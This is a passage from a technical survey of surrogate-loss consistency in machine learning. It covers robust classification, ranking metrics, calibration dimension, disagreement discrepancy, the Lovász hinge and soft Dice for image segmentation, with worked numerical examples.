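The bound allows an excess error of 0.68, and the actual excess is 0.6. In the label-noise example, the target loss has a gap of zero because one linear classifier is best at every input, but the logistic loss has a gap of about 0.24. With that gap, the bound allows an excess error of 0.66, while the actual excess on the noisy labels is 0.4.

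When a class can give any single input any score, as the functions wx can at every x except zero, the new bound is the classical one rearranged. It adds information when the class limits the score at individual inputs. If no score can exceed 0.1 in absolute value, a wrong prediction adds only a tenth as much hinge loss as it would without the limit, and Γ multiplies its argument by ten.

Zhong derives Γ explicitly for linear models with bounded weights and for neural networks with one hidden layer, and extends the bounds to cross-entropy and related multiclass losses. No useful bound exists in general for Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss. Since the common smooth losses all share the square-root rate, Zhong suggests using the minimizability gaps to choose between them. But the gap depends on the unknown data distribution, and Zhong writes that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize"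 it. The bounds can be used to explain a failure such as the one above, but not to rule one out in advance.

### Predictions that must survive a small change

For some targets, no convex surrogate works even when the model can reach the surrogate's minimum. In adversarially robust classification, a prediction counts as correct only if it stays correct when an adversary moves the input by any distance up to γ. For a linear model whose weight vector has length 1, such a move changes the score by at most γ, so a prediction counts as correct only if its margin exceeds γ. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama proved in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) and a later corrigendum that no convex margin loss is consistent for this target with linear models.

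The proof considers an input whose label is equally likely to be plus or minus. The expected surrogate loss of a score s is (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2, which is convex and symmetric around zero, so a score of zero minimizes it. But at that score the adversary can force an error whatever the label is, while a score beyond γ is wrong only half the time.

The same thing happens when the two labels are almost equally likely. If an input has a 52% chance of being positive, the score that minimizes its expected logistic loss is about 0.08. With γ = 0.1, the adversary can always turn this score into an error, whereas a score of 0.11 would fail only 48% of the time. Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can work if every input's label probability is at least a fixed distance from one half.

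They also found nonconvex losses that pass their test, such as the sigmoid loss shifted to the right, 1/(1 + e^(β−m)) with its sign reversed so that it falls as the margin m grows:

φ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(m−β)), with β > 0

For this loss, φ(s) + φ(−s) has a peak at zero, which pushes scores away from the boundary. In an illustration with γ = 0.1, a shifted ramp loss, which has a similar shape, left 1.2% of points within the adversary's reach, compared with 10.4% for a shifted hinge loss. However, the test applies to one input at a time, and a single model from a restricted class may be unable to make the best prediction at every input. The original paper treated passing the test as sufficient for consistency, but the corrigendum withdrew that claim after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample.

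### Rankings that sorting cannot produce

A search engine usually gives each document a score and sorts by it. One common measure of the ranking is *average precision*. At the position of each relevant document, it takes the share of documents so far that are relevant, then averages these shares. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, proved that no surrogate that is convex in the scores is consistent for average precision or for expected reciprocal rank, another search metric.

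An example shows why convexity is a problem. Suppose that of the people who search for "mercury", 5 in 13 mean the planet and the rest mean the metal. Document A is about the planet, and documents B and C are about the metal.

| Ranking | Average precision, planet | Average precision, metal | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.58 | 0.744 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.705 |
| B, C, A | 0.33 | 1 | 0.744 |

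When exactly 5 in 13 people mean the planet, document A should come first or last, but not in the middle. First is better if slightly more people mean the planet, and last is better if slightly fewer do. At exactly 5 in 13, a consistent surrogate must therefore have near-minimal risk for some scores that rank A first and for others that rank A last.

If the surrogate is convex, every weighted average of these two sets of scores also has near-minimal risk. As the weight shifts gradually from one set to the other, A's score must at some point equal the higher of the other two. A tiny adjustment there puts A between them and hardly changes the surrogate risk. The surrogate risk can therefore be arbitrarily close to its minimum while average precision remains 0.038 below the best.

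This problem does not affect discounted cumulative gain. Each document contributes to that metric separately, according to its relevance and position, so sorting by expected relevance gives the best ranking and a convex surrogate can be consistent. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Usunier and Calauzènes) shows that if any convex method of scoring and sorting is consistent for a metric, then so is a method based on regression. When regression is not consistent, every consistent surrogate has local minima that can trap gradient descent on some data.

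### How many outputs a model needs

Another solution is to give the model more outputs than there are documents. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, define the *convex calibration dimension* of a target loss as the smallest number of real-valued outputs for which a convex consistent surrogate exists. For star ratings judged by their distance from the true rating, the dimension is one, because the absolute error is convex and the median minimizes it. For ordinary classification, the dimension is nearly the number of classes.

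Counting equations gives a lower bound on d, the number of outputs a consistent surrogate needs. Where the average surrogate loss is minimized, its slope with respect to each output must be zero, which gives d equations. With n possible labels, the label probabilities can vary in n − 1 independent directions. At least n − 1 − d of these directions keep the equations satisfied, and the same outputs remain optimal along them. The link maps the same outputs to the same prediction, so the surrogate can be consistent only if one prediction is best along all of those directions.

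With three equally likely classes, any change in the probabilities makes some class less likely than another, and the opposite change reverses their order. No class remains the best choice in both directions, so three-class classification needs at least two outputs.

For average precision with r documents, Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that the number of outputs must grow with the square of r. The search example shows why, since the best ranking there depends on B and C being relevant together. One number per document and one per pair would be enough, or 6 numbers for 3 documents and 5,050 for 100. But this moves the difficulty from training to prediction, because finding the best ranking from these numbers is a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard in general.

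### Degrees of inconsistency

Since sorting is so much easier, it matters how much an inconsistent surrogate can lose. In the search example, the wrong order lost only 0.038. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, use the calibration function to measure this shortfall. They call a surrogate consistent up to level η if its calibration function is zero up to η and positive beyond it. Minimising the surrogate then guarantees a target risk within η of the best, but not any closer.

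They applied this to average precision with the quadratic surrogate, using one parameter per document so that sorting the documents by these parameters gives the predicted ranking. For five documents the level was about 0.08, so training this surrogate to its minimum would leave average precision at most about 0.08 below the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond that level, the lower bound on its calibration function rises faster than the bound for the consistent version, which uses parameters for pairs of documents. A moderate target accuracy may therefore require less precise training.

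This tradeoff is good for short lists, but the level rises with the number of documents. The result also assumes that the model can produce any score for each document, so restricted model classes can introduce further failures.

Struminsky and colleagues describe a trade-off for classes arranged in a tree, where the target loss is the distance between the predicted and true classes. When all classes in a branch share a score, smaller branches lower the attainable error, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with depth, and so can the precision that training needs. The grouped sequences in the previous section are a two-level case of this trade-off.

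### Surrogates in use before anyone checked them

A model trained on patients at one hospital may fail at another that has no labelled data. Since 2023, researchers have estimated this risk by training a second model, the *critic*, to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it on the new. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's rate of disagreement on the new data minus its rate on the old. A large value means the old data leave the right answers on the new data uncertain. Researchers use it to bound a model's error, detect harmful changes in the data and train more robust models.

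Disagreement is a step function, so all these methods train the critic on surrogates. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two of the surrogates in use are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. They studied unrestricted critics because no H-consistency analysis yet covers modern deep networks.

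One of the two surrogates uses cross-entropy for agreement. For disagreement, it averages −ln q_c over every class c except the first model's answer y, where q_c is the critic's probability for class c. Suppose there are five classes and an input is twice as common in the new data as in the old. The critic should disagree there, because it gains twice as much on the new data as it loses on the old. The surrogate loss at this input is proportional to

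−ln q_y − (2/4) Σ ln q_c

where the sum runs over the other four classes. It is lowest when q_y is 1/3 and each of the other four probabilities is 1/6. The likeliest class is still y, so the critic agrees when it should disagree. With only two classes, the other class would get the remaining 2/3 and the critic would disagree.

Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −ln(1 − q_y), which does not require the critic to spread its probability evenly. Across 130 combinations of models and changes in the data, the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the other older surrogate in almost 80% of cases. They also used heart-disease data with five classes to test whether it could detect a harmful change from only ten new patients. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

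They also state that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the five-class example contradicts this. The surrogate loss there becomes −ln q_y − 2 ln(1 − q_y), which is lowest at q_y = 1/3 regardless of how the other four classes divide the remaining 2/3. The critic disagrees if one of them gets all of it and agrees if they share it equally, but the surrogate loss is the same in both cases. The link causes this failure because it picks the most likely class. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever q_y is below one half would reduce the problem to two classes, for which the guarantee holds.

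## The Lovász hinge and the problem it solves

The Lovász hinge is another surrogate that came into wide use before anyone knew whether it was consistent. Yu and Blaschko (2015) proposed it in *The Lovász Hinge* for losses computed on many yes-or-no predictions together. It is best known as a surrogate for IoU in image segmentation. It is convex and, in a precise sense, as close to IoU as a convex function can be. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve (2022) proved in *The Structured Abstain Problem and the Lovász Hinge* that this closeness does not make it consistent, and identified the problem it does solve.

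### A loss on sets of mistakes

The construction starts by writing the loss as a function of the set of mispredicted pixels. Let G be the true region and M the set of pixels that the model gets wrong, either by missing them or by marking them when it should not. The *Jaccard loss*, which is 1 − IoU, is then

J(M) = |M| / |G ∪ M|

In the earlier example with an IoU of 3/7, the model missed one pixel and wrongly marked three, so J = 4/7.

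A set function is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a new mistake never adds more to a larger set of mistakes than to a smaller set inside it. It is *supermodular* if a new mistake never adds less to the larger set, and *modular* if each mistake adds the same amount regardless of the others, as with the Hamming loss.

Suppose the true region has m pixels, and the model misses n of them and wrongly marks p pixels outside the region. The Jaccard loss is (n + p)/(m + p). One more missed pixel adds 1/(m + p) to the loss, and one more wrongly marked pixel adds (m − n)/((m + p)(m + p + 1)). Neither amount grows as mistakes accumulate, so the Jaccard loss is submodular.

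In 2018 Kerdoncuff and Emonet disputed this in a note called *IoU is not submodular*. Berman, Blaschko and colleagues (2018) replied in *Yes, IoU loss is submodular* that the note had wrongly treated the loss as a function of the marked pixels instead of the mispredicted ones. Suppose the true region is a single pixel. If the model has marked only that pixel, also marking a background pixel raises the loss from 0 to 1/2. If the model has marked nothing, marking the background pixel leaves the loss at 1. The loss therefore rises more when the pixel is added to the larger set of marked pixels, which violates submodularity. But the model that marked nothing had already mispredicted the true pixel, so it has the larger set of mispredicted pixels, and adding to that set raises the loss less, as submodularity requires.

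The Dice loss, 1 minus the Dice coefficient, is neither submodular nor supermodular, even as a function of the set of mispredicted pixels, as Yu and Blaschko (2016) proved in *A Convex Surrogate Operator for General Non-Modular Loss Functions*. If the true region has two pixels, missing the first adds 1/3 to the loss and missing the second adds 2/3, so the increases grow. With false alarms they shrink, because the first adds 1/5 and the second adds 2/15. Dice and IoU always agree on which of two segmentations of an image is better, but their losses can differ in submodularity because it depends on the size of the steps between scores as well as on their order.

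Yu and Blaschko also built a convex surrogate for such losses by splitting them into a submodular and a supermodular part and treating each separately. On synthetic data with six predictions at a time, training with it gave a Dice loss of 0.112, compared with 0.150 for the ordinary hinge loss.

### Building the extension

A network outputs real numbers, so each pixel has a degree of error instead of being simply right or wrong. The *Lovász extension* turns a function of sets into a function of these errors. It sorts the pixels from largest error to smallest and adds them to the set of mistakes one at a time. Each error is weighted by how much adding its pixel increases the loss, and the extension is the sum of the weighted errors.

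Suppose an image has three pixels, two of them in the true region, with errors of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Pixel | Error | Jaccard loss once it joins | Weight | Error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | 0.9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.450 |
| Background | 0.4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.067 |
| Foreground | 0.2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.067 |

The total is about 0.583. The weights are also the gradient, so raising the first error by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.005. A pixel's weight depends on its place in the order. The background pixel would have a weight of 1/3 if its error were the largest and 0 if it were the smallest.

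The same number is an average of ordinary Jaccard losses. If we draw a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and count every pixel whose error exceeds it as a mistake, there is a 10% chance of no mistakes, a 50% chance that only the first pixel is wrong, a 20% chance that only the first two are, and a 20% chance that all three are. The average loss is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.583.

This view shows why the extension is *tight*, meaning that no convex function can come closer to the Jaccard loss from below. The errors (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) are a weighted average of the vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which describe the four sets of mistakes. A convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values, so a convex function that never exceeds the Jaccard loss on actual sets of mistakes can be at most 0.583 here.

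The extension is convex because the loss is submodular. Each order of the pixels gives a fixed set of weights, which defines a linear function of the errors. Submodularity means diminishing returns, so moving a larger error ahead of the smaller one just before it never lowers the total. Sorting the errors from largest to smallest therefore gives the highest total. (Starting with the background pixel, for instance, would make all three weights 1/3 and the total 0.5.) The extension is thus the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is always convex.

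Lovász proved in 1983 that submodularity is also necessary for the extension to be convex. For the Dice loss with two foreground pixels, the extension is 1/3 at the error vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). At their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), it is 1/2, whereas a convex function could be at most 1/3 there.

The tightest convex extension of a set function is NP-hard to compute in general. For a submodular function, most of the computation is a sort, which takes about n log n steps for n pixels. Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko (2017) point out in *The Lovász-Softmax loss* that a running count of the intersection and the union then gives each Jaccard weight in constant time. Two older general-purpose surrogates, margin rescaling and slack rescaling, require a search for the worst possible labelling at every step, which Yu and Blaschko note is NP-hard when the loss is submodular.

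### The hinge and softmax versions

To get a surrogate for training, the errors have to come from the model's scores. The Lovász hinge uses the ordinary hinge loss of each pixel,

eᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢfᵢ)

and applies the Lovász extension to these errors. For a single pixel this is just the hinge loss, and if the target is the number of wrong pixels it is the sum of their hinge losses.

A pixel with a score of zero has an error of 1, and a pixel with a score of magnitude 1 and the wrong sign has an error of 2. The surrogate therefore equals the Jaccard loss when every pixel either is correct by a margin of at least 1 or has a score of zero. When every score is 1 or −1, it equals twice the Jaccard loss. The tightness result concerns the first case, in which the pixels counted as wrong have scores that favour neither label.

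Lovász-Softmax is the multiclass version. For each class, a pixel's error is 1 minus its predicted probability if the pixel belongs to the class, and the predicted probability if it does not. The loss applies the Lovász extension to these errors and averages the results over the classes. It is convex in the probabilities but not in the scores the network computes them from.

If a class is absent from an image, any non-empty set of mistakes has a Jaccard loss of 1. The largest error then has a weight of 1 and the others 0, so a single pixel receives the whole gradient for that class. Berman and colleagues leave absent classes out of the average when the goal is a high IoU over a whole dataset, where one misclassified pixel has little effect.

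### Which target the surrogate fits

Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2019), in *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, developed a method for working out what a piecewise-linear convex surrogate is good for. A surrogate *embeds* a discrete loss if every discrete prediction has a point of its own among the possible scores, such that

- the surrogate at that point equals the discrete loss, whatever the true label is, and
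- the point minimises the expected surrogate loss exactly when the prediction minimises the expected discrete loss.

For the hinge loss, the two points are 1 and −1. At these points, the loss is 0 if the prediction is right and 2 if it is wrong, so the hinge loss embeds twice the error count.

They proved that every piecewise-linear convex surrogate embeds some discrete loss and, with some link, is consistent for it. The Lovász hinge must therefore be consistent for some discrete loss. To identify that loss, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve looked for a finite set of points that always includes a minimiser.

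We can ignore scores above 1 or below −1, because they don't reduce the loss when a pixel is correct and they increase it when a pixel is wrong. The remaining scores form a square for two pixels, and a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent for more. The square divides into eight triangles, and the surrogate is linear on each triangle for all four possible labellings. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, and at every corner each pixel's score is −1, 0 or 1. The same holds for any number of pixels.

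Scores of 1 and −1 stand for foreground and background. A score of 0 stands for neither, and amounts to abstaining on that pixel. If W is the set of pixels that the model labels wrongly, A is the set on which it abstains, and f is the set function, the surrogate at such a point equals

f(W) + f(W ∪ A)

This is the loss in the *structured abstain problem*, in which a model may abstain on any subset of the pixels. A wrong pixel counts in both terms, while an abstention counts only in the second. A model that never abstains has a loss of 2f(W), twice the original target loss, and one that abstains on every pixel has a loss of f(all pixels), whatever the true labels are.

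Diminishing returns favour abstention. Suppose every labelling is equally likely. A guess that gets the set S wrong under one labelling gets all the other pixels wrong under the opposite one. By submodularity, f(S) plus f(the rest) is at least f(all pixels), so the average hinge loss of a guess is at least f(all pixels). Abstaining everywhere has a loss of exactly f(all pixels), which is strictly lower than the average for any guess unless f is modular.

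### Two pixels

The simplest example has two pixels and a target loss of 1 whether one pixel is wrong or both are. Suppose the labelling "both foreground" has probability 0.375 and each of the other three has probability 5/24, or about 0.208.

| Scores | Meaning | Expected surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Abstain on both | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Both foreground | 1.25 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | One foreground, one abstention | 1.42 |
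| Any other mix of −1, 0 and 1 | | 1.58 |

"Both foreground" is the best labelling, since it is wrong with probability 0.625 and any other is wrong with probability 0.79. But its expected surrogate loss is twice 0.625, or 1.25, while abstaining on both pixels gives a loss of 1. The surrogate is therefore minimized when both scores are zero.

If one of the other three labellings has probability 0.375 instead, the table is the same with the signs changed, and the minimum is still at (0, 0). A link must map these scores to a single labelling, which will be wrong in three of the four cases, and this error is due entirely to the relaxation.

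*Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve, 2025), an extended version of their paper, proves that no link makes the Lovász hinge consistent, however many pixels there are, if the set function is increasing, submodular but not modular, and the same for every true labelling. The proof starts with a distribution in which one labelling is slightly more likely than the rest. That labelling is the best prediction, but a prediction that abstains on some pixels has the lowest surrogate loss. Reversing the favoured labels on those pixels gives a second distribution with a different best labelling but the same surrogate minimiser. A link can map that minimiser to only one labelling, so it gives the wrong answer for at least one of the two distributions.

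### The Jaccard loss

That theorem does not cover the Jaccard loss, because the Jaccard loss depends on the true labels. A false alarm increases the loss more when the true region is small. Label-dependent losses need separate treatment because some are trivial to minimize. For example, if a loss counts only missed foreground pixels, marking every pixel as foreground is always best. For the Jaccard loss, Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that the Lovász hinge with the sign link is inconsistent whenever there are at least three pixels.

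A small example rules out other links, which their proof does not. Suppose an object covers exactly one pixel and could be in any of three positions, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Prediction | Expected Jaccard loss | Expected surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the first position | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Mark the first two | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Mark all three | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Mark nothing | 1 | 2 |
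| Abstain on all three | n/a | 1 |

The best prediction is to mark the first position. The surrogate is lowest when all three scores are zero, and its next-lowest value among combinations of −1, 0 and 1 is 1.17. The minimiser would stay the same if the second or third position were the most likely, even though the best prediction would change. A link therefore cannot always recover the best prediction from the minimiser. Adding pixels that are certainly background does not change this, so no link can make the Lovász hinge consistent for the Jaccard loss on three or more pixels.

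Nearly minimizing the surrogate risk can still leave a large Jaccard loss. If training ends with all three scores at −0.01, the surrogate risk is 1.01, just 0.01 above the minimum, but the sign link marks nothing and the expected Jaccard loss is 1 instead of 0.6.

Lovász-Softmax has the same problem. If a two-class model trains on the foreground class alone, the Lovász-Softmax loss is half the Lovász hinge at a score of 2q − 1, where q is the predicted probability of foreground. In the example, the minimum is at q = 1/2 for all three positions, again regardless of which is most likely.

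### When the inconsistency matters

In both examples, no labelling reaches a probability of one half. If one labelling does have a probability above one half, the Lovász hinge recovers it, both for the Jaccard loss and for the loss that equals 1 for any mistake, because both losses obey the triangle inequality. Compared with predicting the likely labelling, any other prediction reduces the loss under each alternative labelling by at most as much as it increases the loss when the likely one is true. Since the likely one is true more than half the time, switching away from it cannot lower the expected loss. Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss also needed a probability above one half.

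However, the condition applies to the labelling of the whole image, so confidence about each pixel is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose there are 100 pixels, and for each of them one label has a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. The most likely labelling gives every pixel its more likely label, but the probability of that labelling is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the loss is 1 whenever at least one pixel is wrong, the surrogate is lowest when all 100 scores are zero. Training each pixel separately with the logistic loss would find the most likely labelling.

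The Jaccard loss is much less extreme when objects are large. If the true region has 1,000 pixels, a missed pixel adds 1/1,000 to the loss at first and 1/1,010 after ten false alarms. This increase barely shrinks, so the loss is nearly modular over that range, and the Lovász hinge is consistent for modular losses. One would therefore expect the most trouble with small objects, or with objects that could plausibly be in several places.

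### Links that abstain

If abstaining is acceptable, the Lovász hinge can be consistent, but the link must be chosen with care. Abstaining on every pixel whose score is close to zero, say below 0.55 in absolute value, does not work in general. In the two-pixel problem, if "both foreground" has probability one half and the other three labelings have one sixth each, then abstaining on both pixels and marking both each have an expected loss of 1, as does every point on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Scores of 0.56 and 0.54 are almost on that line, but the threshold marks the first pixel and abstains on the second, which has an expected loss of 1.33.

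The links that Finocchiaro and colleagues constructed avoid splitting scores that are close together. Each link sorts the scores by absolute value, finds a sufficiently wide gap between neighbours, keeps the signs of the scores above the gap and abstains on those below it. The gap can also lie above the largest score or below the smallest, so the link may abstain on every pixel or on none. With k pixels, there is always at least one gap of width 1/k or more. When there are several, a setting τ between 0 and 1 determines which one the link uses, and a higher τ generally means more abstentions. The same link works for every increasing submodular loss, including the Jaccard loss.

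For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, 1/k is about 0.000015. The link is consistent, but the scores that lead to good and bad predictions can be extremely close together, so the guarantee may hold only when the surrogate risk is very near its minimum.

They tested these links on Pascal VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects. They trained a network with the Lovász hinge as its loss to separate objects of any kind from the background. Accuracy and IoU in the table count only the pixels where the link did not abstain.

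| τ | Pixels abstained on | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% | 87.91% | 0.641 |
| 0.5 | 0.89% | 88.25% | 0.648 |
| 1 | 5.58% | 89.85% | 0.683 |

Dropping uncertain pixels would make almost any model more accurate, so a rise in accuracy is expected. For accuracy to rise from 87.91% to 89.85%, however, the signs of the scores must have been right on only about 55% of the pixels that the link dropped at τ = 1, which means the link abstained where the network was doing little better than chance.

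The experiment did not include a network that was trained with another loss and abstained on an equal number of its least certain pixels, so it cannot show whether the Lovász hinge is especially good at locating uncertainty. Even so, the small share of abstentions suggests that the blind spot at zero affects few pixels in photographs like these. This is consistent with the IoU gains that Berman and colleagues report for Lovász losses on the same collection.

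With more than two classes, the usual target is the Jaccard loss of each class against all the others, averaged over the classes. Applying the Lovász hinge to each class in this way allows incoherent predictions, such as assigning a pixel to two classes while abstaining on a third. Finocchiaro and colleagues also tried a more compact encoding, introduced by Ramaswamy and colleagues in 2018, that writes each class as a binary string. Combined with a link that abstains only on whole pixels, this encoding gives a consistent surrogate for some multiclass losses, but not for the averaged Jaccard loss. It is still not known whether the Lovász hinge is consistent for any sensible version of that loss with abstention.

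## What soft Dice converges to, and the alternative of estimating probabilities first

Soft Dice, the usual surrogate for the Dice coefficient, is neither convex nor piecewise linear, so the analysis of the Lovász hinge does not apply to it. Under one definition of Dice, its minimisers also optimise Dice, but the model's outputs at those minimisers are not probability estimates. The alternative is to train a model to estimate probabilities and use the metric only when choosing which pixels to label as foreground.

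As a loss, soft Dice is

L = 1 − 2Σpᵢyᵢ / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for pixel i and yᵢ is its label. Implementations often add a small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction, so that an empty prediction for an empty image does not give 0/0. Write S for the denominator and D for the fraction itself, which is the current soft Dice score. The gradient is then

∂L/∂pᵢ = (D − 2yᵢ) / S

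Raising the predicted probability of a foreground pixel lowers the loss at a rate of (2 − D)/S, while raising it for a background pixel increases the loss at a rate of D/S. At a Dice score of D = 0.5, one foreground pixel therefore affects the loss as much as three background pixels. Both rates grow as S shrinks, so small objects still produce large gradients. Cross-entropy weights every pixel equally, which is a drawback when a tumour fills a thousandth of the scan.

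A common variant squares the terms in the denominator:

L = 1 − 2Σpᵢyᵢ / (Σpᵢ² + Σyᵢ²)

With D and S redefined to match, its gradient is 2(Dpᵢ − yᵢ)/S. It depends on the pixel's own probability as well as its label, which changes the solution that training converges to. *Theoretical Analysis and Experimental Validation of Volume Bias of Soft Dice Optimized Segmentation Maps* (Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) calls the plain denominator an acceptable choice. The theorems below concern the plain version.

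### The best mask when labels are uncertain

Experts often disagree about where an organ or tumour ends. Let mᵢ be the probability that pixel i is foreground, for example the share of experts who marked it, and let M be the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected volume of the object. If a mask covers V pixels, its Dice score against the average label is twice the sum of mᵢ over those pixels, divided by V + M.

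Adding a pixel to the mask adds 2mᵢ to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. The score rises if 2mᵢ is greater than the current score and falls if it is smaller. The best mask therefore contains every pixel whose foreground probability exceeds half the best achievable Dice, and none whose probability is below that. *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* (Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues, 2022) proves this rule and works out what it implies for volume. Since Dice cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above one half, the threshold for accuracy. The Dice-optimal mask is therefore never smaller than the accuracy-optimal one.

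Suppose a region of volume 1 certainly belongs to the object, and a region of volume 4 belongs to it with probability 0.4. The object's expected volume is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6.

| Mask | Volume | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Certain region only | 1 | 2/3.6 = 0.556 |
| Both regions | 5 | 5.2/7.6 = 0.684 |

Half of 0.684 is 0.342, which is below 0.4, so the best mask includes the uncertain region. Its volume is 5, nearly twice the expected volume of 2.6. A model that minimises cross-entropy and marks pixels above one half would mark a volume of only 1, but the sum of its probabilities before thresholding would equal the expected volume.

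If the mask must have the expected volume, the best one covers the certain region and 1.6 units of the uncertain one, for a Dice score of 0.631. Nordström and colleagues proved that once the volume is fixed, the same masks maximise accuracy and Dice, so the two metrics differ only in which volume is best.

They also computed the optimal masks for real scans that several experts had outlined. The table gives the average ratio of each mask's volume to the expected volume.

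| Structure | Accuracy-optimal | Dice-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary bladder (5 experts) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neurovascular bundles (5 experts) | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Lung nodules (4 experts) | 1.00 | 1.43 |

The bladder has a clear outline, and both masks have the right volume. The neurovascular bundles are thin and hard to see, and the two masks' volumes are wrong in opposite directions. For lung nodules, the ratios that average 1.00 range from 0 to 2, and the Dice-optimal ratio reached 4. The rule gives a ratio of 4 for a nodule that only one of the four experts marked. Every pixel in it has probability 0.25 and the best Dice is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2 and the mask includes the whole nodule.

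### The minimisers of soft Dice

Nordström, Maki and colleagues proved in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (2023) that the minimisers of soft Dice follow the same rule. The output is 1 wherever the foreground probability exceeds half the best Dice and 0 wherever it is lower. Only pixels exactly at the threshold can take a value in between.

The proof treats a soft prediction as a mixture of masks. Suppose the model outputs 1 in the certain region and 0.5 in the uncertain one. Thresholding at 0.5 or below gives a mask of both regions, which scores 0.684, and a higher threshold gives a mask of only the certain region, which scores 0.556. The soft Dice score is 0.643, an average of these two scores with more weight on the larger mask. An average cannot exceed the highest score in it, so no soft prediction can score higher than the best mask.

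A second theorem covers predictions that are close to optimal. If a sequence of predictions approaches the lowest possible soft Dice loss, then thresholding them at any fixed value between 0 and 1 gives masks whose Dice scores approach the best possible. Soft Dice is therefore consistent for Dice measured against the average label.

A third theorem shows that the volume of a minimiser, as a fraction of the image, lies between M² and 1, and that no narrower limits hold in general. Both extremes can occur when, for example, an object covers 10% of the image on average, 1% of the image is certainly foreground, and every other pixel has a 1/11 probability of being foreground. Marking only the certain part gives a Dice score of 0.02/0.11, or 0.18, and marking the entire image gives the same score, 0.2/1.1, so a tiny change in the probabilities could change the best mask from 1% of the image to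 all of it.

To check that gradient descent finds these minimisers, Nordström and colleagues ran it on nine pelvic structures and on synthetic images. They left out the network, which would add its own difficulties, and gave each pixel an adjustable output with a random starting value. After 200 steps, the outputs differed from the predicted zeros and ones by 0.001 or less on average. Small structures took longer to converge. After 20 steps, the average difference was 0.001 for the bladder but 0.417 for the penile bulb. Nonconvexity does little harm in this setting because a ratio of two linear functions never changes direction along a straight line, so every local minimum in the probabilities is global.

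If the volume of the label is always 2.6 in the example above, the loss with the squared denominator is lowest when the output in the uncertain region is 0.51, which is neither the true probability of 0.4 nor an extreme value. Thresholding at one half still gives the best mask, but 0.51 is barely above the threshold. With a true probability of 0.37, the loss is lowest at an output of 0.48, so thresholding drops the uncertain region and Dice is 0.575 when it could have been 0.663. The consistency theorem for the plain denominator therefore does not extend to the squared one.

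Even when the plain version of soft Dice succeeds, it provides only a mask, which is not enough for some uses. In the example, it outputs 1 for the uncertain region, and it would do the same if the probability were 0.9. A doctor planning radiotherapy might want to lower the threshold to include doubtful tissue, but every threshold gives the same mask. Summing the outputs gives a volume of 5 instead of 2.6. This is a specification gap, not a relaxation gap, because Dice itself does not reward a model for reporting its uncertainty or getting the volume right.

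### Two definitions of Dice

The theorems above compare a mask with the average label. *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias* (Bertels, Robben and colleagues, 2019) instead compares the mask with each possible label separately and then averages the scores. A network that trains on one expert's outline at a time also minimises the loss defined this way.

The two definitions agree if every possible label has the same volume, and nearly agree if the volume varies little. Otherwise their optimal masks can differ. In the example, the uncertain region could be one block that is all foreground or all background, or it could be four blocks of volume 1 that vary independently.

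| Definition | Certain region only | Both regions |
|---|---|---|
| Dice of the average label | 0.556 | 0.684 |
| Average Dice, single block | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Average Dice, four independent blocks | 0.603 | 0.662 |

With a single block, the best choice is to leave it out. Marking it gives a perfect score 40% of the time and a score of 1/3 otherwise, while leaving it out gives a perfect score 60% of the time. With four blocks, the total volume is more predictable and the best choice is the same as for the average label.

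Bertels and colleagues found this pattern by calculating the expected soft Dice loss numerically. For a single uncertain region, the output that minimizes the expected loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the true probability passes one half, so the model underestimates the volume below that point and overestimates it above. With 4 or 16 independent regions, the jump happens at a lower probability, and overestimation becomes more common. The bias also grows with the size of the uncertain area. Cross-entropy has no such bias under either definition. The output that minimizes it is the true probability for each pixel, and these probabilities sum to the expected volume whether or not the pixels are independent.

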